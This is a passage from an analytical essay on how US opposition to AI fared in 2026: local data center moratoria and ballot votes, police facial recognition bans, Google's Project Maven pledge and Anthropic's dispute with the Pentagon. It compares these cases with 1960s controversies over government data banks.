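Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Kolb criticizes earlier nuclear studies for drawing more causal conclusions than they had cases to support, and the same objection applies here. In Kolb's own results, the apparent advantage of small countries disappeared once the four that never built reactors were left out. Similarly, without the tax returns and the census, the table here would contain no limit that clearly lasted.

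The conditions also tend to occur together. A system that nobody uses yet has few people to defend it and usually still needs money or permission. Early action, few backers and a need for consent may therefore be three signs of the same thing. Kolb had this problem too, since the countries that kept nuclear power out entirely were also smaller, with more hostile publics and more divided leaders.

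Well-documented disputes are easier to study than quiet decisions. A hearing leaves a transcript, but an official who drops a plan because it might cause trouble may leave no record. Maas argues that this makes people underestimate how often restraint happens, and has collected about 160 possible cases, many of which still need checking. Systems that nobody opposed are also missing from the record, including some that might have deserved opposition. The ten cases therefore cannot show how often opposition succeeds, only how its results differed once a dispute had become public.

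## Opposition to AI deployment today

Opponents of AI in the United States have won most of their victories against data centers, the large halls of computers where companies run AI models. These are unrelated to the statistics center of 1965, despite the shared name. A company that wants to build one usually needs permission from a town or county. Opponents have also tried to limit what police do with AI and which contracts AI companies accept, but with less success, because police and the military have often found another supplier or another way to get the same result.

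### How a moratorium works

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 moratoria on new data centers in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. By the end of October the total was over 300. A Tom's Hardware headline, *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*, gives a much higher figure, probably because the two counts include different things.

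A moratorium is a temporary ban on one kind of building while a local government decides how to regulate it. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, analyzed the texts of 348 of them, including some on solar farms and battery storage. The usual sequence runs as follows:

1. A developer applies to build a data center, and officials find that the zoning code, the local rules on what people may build where, has no category for one.
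2. The council or county board votes, often at a single meeting, to stop accepting or deciding applications for a fixed period.
3. Staff study the likely effects on power, water and noise, and draft permanent rules.
4. The council adopts the rules and lifts the moratorium, extends it, or lets it run out.

The median moratorium on data center construction lasts a year. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that state laws often allow no more than that. A long ban also risks a court ruling that the government has in effect taken the owner's land and must pay for it.

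Courts in Pennsylvania and Virginia have held that local governments lack the power to impose moratoria, and West Virginia outlawed them for data centers in 2025. Unable to impose a moratorium, Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, began requiring special approval in March 2025 for projects it had previously allowed automatically in certain industrial areas. Applications it had already accepted could continue under the old rules.

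Moratoria have ended in different ways. Social Circle, Georgia, extended a 90-day pause once and then replaced it with a permit requirement in January 2026. Mason, Michigan, lifted its pause after less than five weeks, when it created a new zoning district for technology companies. The pauses in two Georgia counties seem to have expired without new rules. DeKalb County, also in Georgia, extended a 100-day pause twice, to nearly a year. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), the survey's website, listed 148 moratoria in force in April and 50 that governments had replaced, rescinded or allowed to expire. Most of the others are too recent to judge, but a moratorium that works as its legal basis requires ends with rules under which companies may build.

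### The votes of 2026

Voters could go further than their councils. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 local measures on data centers on the ballot in November went against the industry.

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed a full ban | 5 |
| Passed a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 |
| Passed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
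| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 |
| Passed zoning rules or financial conditions | 3 |
| Refused a rezoning or another step that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for new projects | 1 |

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) puts the count for the year to mid-November at 46 of 47. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on December 15.

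These results are a poor guide to national opinion because Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and measures tend to reach the ballot in places that already have a dispute. But some margins were very large, as in Monterey Park, California, where 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*). *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that some disputes have also led to recall elections against local officials.

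Since the vote in Grove City, Ohio, any development there that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day needs the voters' approval. This is close to the condition behind the longest-lasting limits on government records, under which officials needed someone else's permission for each new use. The Grove City rule will still apply after the present dispute ends, but it is based on a project's size, so voters will not be asked what the computers are for.

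Local councils continued to restrict data centers after the midterm elections. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium within a week, although nobody had applied to build a large data center there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. The Memphis council, which had tied 6 to 6 in October on an 18-month pause, approved one of 135 days.

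State politicians have been more cautious. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* reports that Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on April 14, 2026, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then issued an executive order that paused some environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year from July 14, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. Lawmakers in 15 states were considering bans or pauses that month, but Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found most governors and legislators reluctant to follow New York.

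### What happened to the blocked projects

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the same group's count as 45 projects worth $68 billion. That was more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. The combined value for the two quarters exceeds the $156 billion that TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports for all of 2025.

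The totals are less informative than they look because they combine cancelled projects with ones that will open a few months late. Developers also announce some projects they would never have built. A delay can also have several causes. Oracle's $165 billion Project Jupiter in New Mexico faced local opposition, permit problems and a power shortage at once. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a forecast that up to half of the projects due to open worldwide that year could be late, and listed power limits, scarce grid equipment and opposition among the causes.

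Some developers sued, and others gave up on a site. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew its request to rezone more than 1,000 acres for a campus backed by Meta. Bommarito finds that developers often turn to the next town or county, which then faces the same pressure and may pass its own moratorium. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, notes that more of the new facilities are now heading for rural areas. ILLIAC IV moved from Illinois to California in a similar way, although with data centers the land, power and tax revenue at stake do matter to the people who stay behind. A town that does not want the noise avoids it even if the next county accepts the building.

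Total construction did not slow. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that the annual rate of spending on building data centers rose for the eleventh month in a row in October 2026, to $105.2 billion, up 93.9 percent from a year earlier. Those figures mostly reflect permission that developers already had. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the moratoria of June 2026 could hardly have affected spending by October. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of which is at an advanced stage of construction. Opposition may have reduced the size of the boom, but the spending figures don't measure that effect. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that moratoria may calm residents for a while without slowing the national buildout.

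### What residents object to

Residents who fight data centers mostly talk about electricity bills, water and noise. Cooling equipment and backup generators make a continuous noise of 75 to 85 decibels outside a large facility, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Once running, the facility may employ only 50 to 150 people, often after the developer has received a tax break. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) said the bill for improving the power grid "doesn't go to the developer."

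Most of these are performance challenges, meaning complaints about how a company builds and runs its computers. A developer can answer them by paying for its own power supply, installing cooling that reuses water, and putting up walls against the noise. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get local consent before the state will issue permits. A company could meet all these demands and still run the same models for the same customers.

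Banning a data center also doesn't change how AI is used, since an office in Boise can use a model running in Texas. If enough states refused sites at once, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, but for cancer research and workplace surveillance alike. Some opponents of data centers are worried about AI itself, but a zoning hearing only lets them oppose a building, and the complaints that count there are about traffic, water and noise.

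### Bans on police facial recognition

Campaigners against police facial recognition directly opposed a use of AI. The software compares a face in a photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a database of known faces and returns a list of likely matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to bar its police and other departments from using it. More than a dozen cities and counties had followed by the end of 2021, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. San Francisco's police had tried the software but stopped by 2017, so officers were not relying on it when the ban passed.

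The bans on facial recognition had exceptions from the start. San Francisco's did not apply to private businesses or to federal agencies at the airport, and the city soon had to amend it because its employees' iPhones used facial recognition to unlock. Portland's ban also covered shops and other businesses open to the public. Boston let its police use a match made by another agency if they had not asked for it.

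Such conditions are hard to enforce. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them after their own cities banned facial recognition software. Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches. San Francisco officers made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. Federal agencies had linked their files in much the same way decades earlier.

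Other governments later relaxed their restrictions. Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval in 2021, and a year later passed a law that allowed it under certain conditions. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and in 2022, as murders rose, allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the city's police had gone well beyond this by using a private camera network that, for about two years, scanned faces in the street and automatically alerted officers when it recognized someone on a watch list.

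Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted 15 states with limits on police facial recognition at the end of 2024. Most of the laws regulate the practice, for instance by requiring a warrant or limiting it to serious crimes. Maine's law, one of the strictest, bars police from running the software themselves and requires them to show probable cause in a serious case before asking the state's motor vehicle office or the FBI to run it. Congress had passed no general limit by the end of 2025. Since February 2025, a European Union law has barred police from scanning faces in public in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

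Proof of harm helped opponents of police facial recognition in Detroit. Police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 because the software had wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to a shoplifter. He sued, and in a June 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

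The oldest American limit on face recognition is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which applies to companies. The state passed it in 2008, after a firm that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers wondered who would get their prints. A company must obtain written consent before it collects a person's fingerprint or face scan. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was deliberate or reckless, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they need not prove any other harm. The federal Privacy Act, by contrast, awards damages only to people who can prove a financial loss.

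The Illinois law had large effects. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over its automatic tagging of faces in photographs, and shut the feature down in 2021. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. Legislators reduced the possible damages in 2024 but kept the consent requirement. The law has lasted 18 years, so it counts as a durable constraint. It does not apply to the police or other public bodies, the users that most worry campaigners.

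In November 2026, voters rejected automated license plate readers, police cameras that record passing cars, according to Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026).

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with software. Google supplied some of the AI. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

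The staff had influence because the contract was small by Google's standards and the company was competing for AI researchers, who could easily find other jobs. But the Pentagon could turn to other contractors, and Palantir, a data analysis company that already worked for the military, took over much of the project. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. An official of the military's Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that the system had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

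Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The company said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Nobody outside Google had to agree to the change. Google's staff were also in a weaker position by then, because the company had dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

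### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. At about the same time OpenAI, a rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar safeguards.

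Anthropic went to court to challenge two parallel supply chain risk designations made under different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

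Anthropic was in a stronger position than Harvard had been in the Cambridge Project, because it could withhold the product as well as its name. It still could not make the Pentagon accept the limit, because other companies sold similar models. Even if the Pentagon had agreed, Anthropic could later have dropped the limit, as Google dropped its pledge, and the public would have had no say in either decision. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the department can rewrite it.

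### Wide concern and few limits

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling center AP-NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. One of them, by Quinnipiac University, found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

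These figures are much better evidence of public feeling than anything that survives from 1966, when members of Congress had to judge it from letters and editorials. They have led to many limits on buildings but few on uses. Comparing today's disputes with the conditions found in the older cases suggests some reasons for this.

| Condition that favored opponents | Data center sites | Police facial recognition | Military contracts |
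|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition came before regular users | Often | In some cities | For Maven, yes; for Claude, no |
| Politicians on both sides joined | Yes | In some states | Little sign of it |
| Sponsor needed someone's consent | Yes, the local government's | Sometimes, the city council's | Yes, the supplier's |
| Few organized backers | No | No | No |
| Documented harm | Yes, near existing sites | Yes, wrongful arrests | Little at the time of the disputes |
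| Hard to replace | No | No | No |
| Someone must approve new uses | New buildings only, in a few towns | In a few places | No |

The clearest weakness is that no single county, police force or company is hard to replace. A developer can try another county, a detective can ask another force, and the Pentagon can hire another company.

Opponents concentrate on data centers partly because a data center needs a permit, so residents know which officials to persuade and when the vote is. Outside a few fields, such as medical devices, a company can sell an AI model to an employer, a landlord or a school without anyone's approval. Opponents who want to limit those uses have to get a new law passed, which has usually been much harder than blocking a proposal.

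The concern is also hard to turn into law. People who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, children, weapons or their electricity bills. People could oppose the National Data Center without settling such differences, but legislators who want to limit a use of AI must decide which use, who may still do it, and what happens to those who break the rule.

Politicians have noticed the public's opposition to AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. The following month, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. Laws like the Illinois ban limit a use of AI directly, but they are narrow, and it is too early to know whether they will last.

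### The case that the opposition is mistaken

Some of the harm from local opposition falls on people who have no vote in the matter. A town that refuses a data center loses tax revenue, and the developer may build in a county with weaker rules or a dirtier power supply. Many of the same local governments have also passed moratoria on solar farms and battery storage, which make it harder to supply the electricity that data centers need. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) quotes President Trump's harsher version of the economic argument, that communities refusing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor."

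A moratorium can also end with little accomplished. Bommarito found that 59 percent of the texts did not define what they banned and only about a quarter gave detailed reasons. Supporters can reply that a pause is short compared with the decades a building will stand, and that places such as Social Circle used the time to write workable rules. That is a good defense of pauses with a plan of work, but a weak one of pauses that simply expire. It applies less well to permanent bans, which shut out even developers willing to pay for their own power and limit noise.

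Bans on facial recognition can leave crimes unsolved. In 2018, police in Maryland used it to identify a man who had just killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper and would not give his name. The software has also improved. In 2019, federal tests found that many programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, but the differences were much smaller for the most accurate programs. Better accuracy answers the objection from Detroit, where the match was wrong, but it strengthens the objection to surveillance, because a program that never made mistakes would let police identify everyone at a demonstration.

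The objection to suppliers setting limits on military AI is that voters elect the government that runs the military, but not Google's staff or Anthropic's directors. An army would be in a strange position if it needed a company's approval each time it used its equipment. This is a strong argument, but it depends on Congress or the courts setting limits where the public wants them. On autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, they have so far left most of the decisions to the Pentagon.

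Supporters of faster development add that the harms of delay are invisible. If a medical discovery comes two years late, the patients it would have helped cannot testify at a hearing. Gallagher's hearings neglected the benefits of research in a similar way. But the harms of deploying a system without delay can also be invisible, because the people harmed may never learn that the system was responsible.

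### How AI differs from the data banks of the 1960s

The National Data Center depended on Congress for money. Private companies own most of today's AI and pay for their own computers, so a hostile committee cannot stop them by withholding funds. The closer comparisons are the credit bureaus, which Congress regulated, and Lotus, which gave in to its customers.

The supply of AI is also global. In 1965 American companies made most of the world's computers, and a federal project could not move abroad. Today a developer can build in another country, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A government can punish people for using such a model, but it cannot recall the copies. The Army had the same difficulty with copies of its tapes.

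More than a billion people use AI, whereas nobody had ever used the National Data Center. Many of those users probably tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. They would still notice at once if a general ban took AI away, as the police in Wayland would have noticed losing their terminal. Users are not organized like police forces, but they could press a company to change its product. Whether they do so depends on how easily they can switch to another product, and on whether the harm falls on them or on someone else.

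Today's opponents have an advantage because local and state governments have a kind of control over AI that nobody had over magnetic tape. An agency could have kept Dunn's tapes in any large room, but the most powerful AI models need buildings that draw as much power as a city, and someone has to approve the land and the grid connection. New York's pause has delayed nearly a gigawatt of capacity, and Texas's audit of its grid has added months to other projects. But this control affects the whole industry at once, and governments cannot use it to restrict some uses of AI and not others.

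The parallel with early computing is closest when federal agencies buy AI. Congress funds these purchases and could attach conditions to the money, as it did when the FBI needed new computers in 1979.
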